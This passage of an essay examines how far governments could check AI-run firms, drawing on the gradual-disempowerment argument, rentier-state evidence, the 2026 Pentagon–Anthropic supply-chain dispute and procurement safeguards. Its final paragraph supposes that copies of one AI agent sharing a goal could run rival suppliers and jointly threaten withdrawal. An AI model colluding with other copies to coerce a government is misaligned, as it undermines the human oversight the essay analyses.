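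Large banks are sometimes prosecuted. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to crimes in 2014 and stayed open. The government could punish them because prosecutors had first checked that regulators would not withdraw their licences.

An AI-run firm could become harder to replace than a bank. If its agents paid a government's pensions and audited its taxes for ten years, the officials who used to do that work would have left. A bank regulator can find another bank to take over the branches, but the government might have nobody who understood how its pension system worked.

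### Would governments need their citizens less?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that dependence on AI could change what governments want. Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army, police and courts. If AI does most of this work, people lose influence even if they keep the vote and no AI seizes power or plans the change.

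Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which are funded mainly by sources such as oil. Such a state does not have to bargain with taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. In the United States, income and payroll taxes on individuals bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so replacing most workers would remove much of the present tax base. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence policy in ways that make them richer still.

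The evidence on oil states is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions may therefore protect citizens, though AI could replace police and judges, which oil never did in Norway.

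*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People who lost their jobs could still vote to slow the technology down. Stan reports that in November 2026, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. Most no longer work, yet they have great political influence, and programmes mainly for them take about a third of US federal spending. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments still need the workers who support pensioners and expect to retire one day.

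The argument also applies to taxes meant to restrain an AI agent. In a country whose wealth is four times its yearly income, a 5% tax on an agent that owned half of all wealth would raise 10% of national income, nearly a third of what rich countries typically collect in tax. A finance minister would then have a strong reason not to break up the agent's firms, much as Delaware has a reason to keep the companies that pay its fees.

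### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In a dispute that began in early 2026, a government instead punished an AI supplier it already used. Anthropic sold Claude to the Pentagon but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the events as the court described them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, and it refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

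The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*.

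The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In April it had refused to suspend the order, citing the risk of managing military technology from the courtroom "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse expected the court to grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

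A government can therefore use a firm's AI and still be willing to confront the firm. The Pentagon could risk a fight with Anthropic because other companies sold similar models. By June it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon had less freedom with SpaceX, which launches many American military satellites. When President Trump fell out with Musk in 2025, officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and reportedly concluded that most were too important to cancel.

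The dispute also did little to stop Anthropic from growing. Its revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, because most of its customers were outside the government. Excluding an AI-run firm from government work would be a weak check on its growth if it sold mainly to the public.

The case also points to a danger in giving officials strong powers over AI-run firms. Anthropic was in trouble for limiting what the government could do with its product, not for its size. A government that could freeze a firm's accounts or cancel its agents' IDs within minutes could use the same powers against companies that criticised it. Quick access to a court reduces this risk, but Anthropic's experience was uneven. It got relief from one designation in 17 days, but eight months later it was still fighting the other.

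### Which safeguards have worked?

Some evidence supports limits on political spending. Audinga Baltrunaite found that after Lithuania banned corporate donations to politicians in 2012, former donors' chances of winning government contracts fell by five percentage points relative to other firms. In the United States, *Citizens United* overturned bans on corporate political advertising in about half the states. Tilman Klumpp and colleagues estimated that this raised Republican candidates' chances of winning state house seats in those states by about four percentage points. Corporate money can therefore affect less prominent elections, even though it failed in many of the big contests of 2026.

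The same ruling prevents Congress from simply restoring the bans. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has proposed that states leave political spending out of the powers they grant to companies. Lawmakers could do this most easily for a new legal form such as Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company, which has no existing members to object. Courts might still treat the restriction as a way around the Constitution, and the human owners could still spend their own money.

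A second supplier keeps a government from depending on one company, though it costs more. In 2014 the American space agency NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts. When Boeing's capsule developed faults in 2024, its two astronauts stayed on the space station and later came home in a SpaceX capsule.

Governments can also plan for a supplier's failure. Britain let the contractor Carillion collapse in 2018 despite its roughly 420 public contracts, and officials kept hospitals and prisons running while they found replacements. Britain now asks its most important suppliers to write plans for an orderly closure. For an AI-run supplier, such a plan would need to provide for copies of the government's data and enough trained people to run essential services for a while without the agents.

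A purchasing office with contracts from two companies would have to find out who controlled each one and which model it used before counting them as alternatives. If both rented the same model, one defect or one export order could stop both. If copies of one agent with a shared goal ran both companies, they could threaten to withdraw together.
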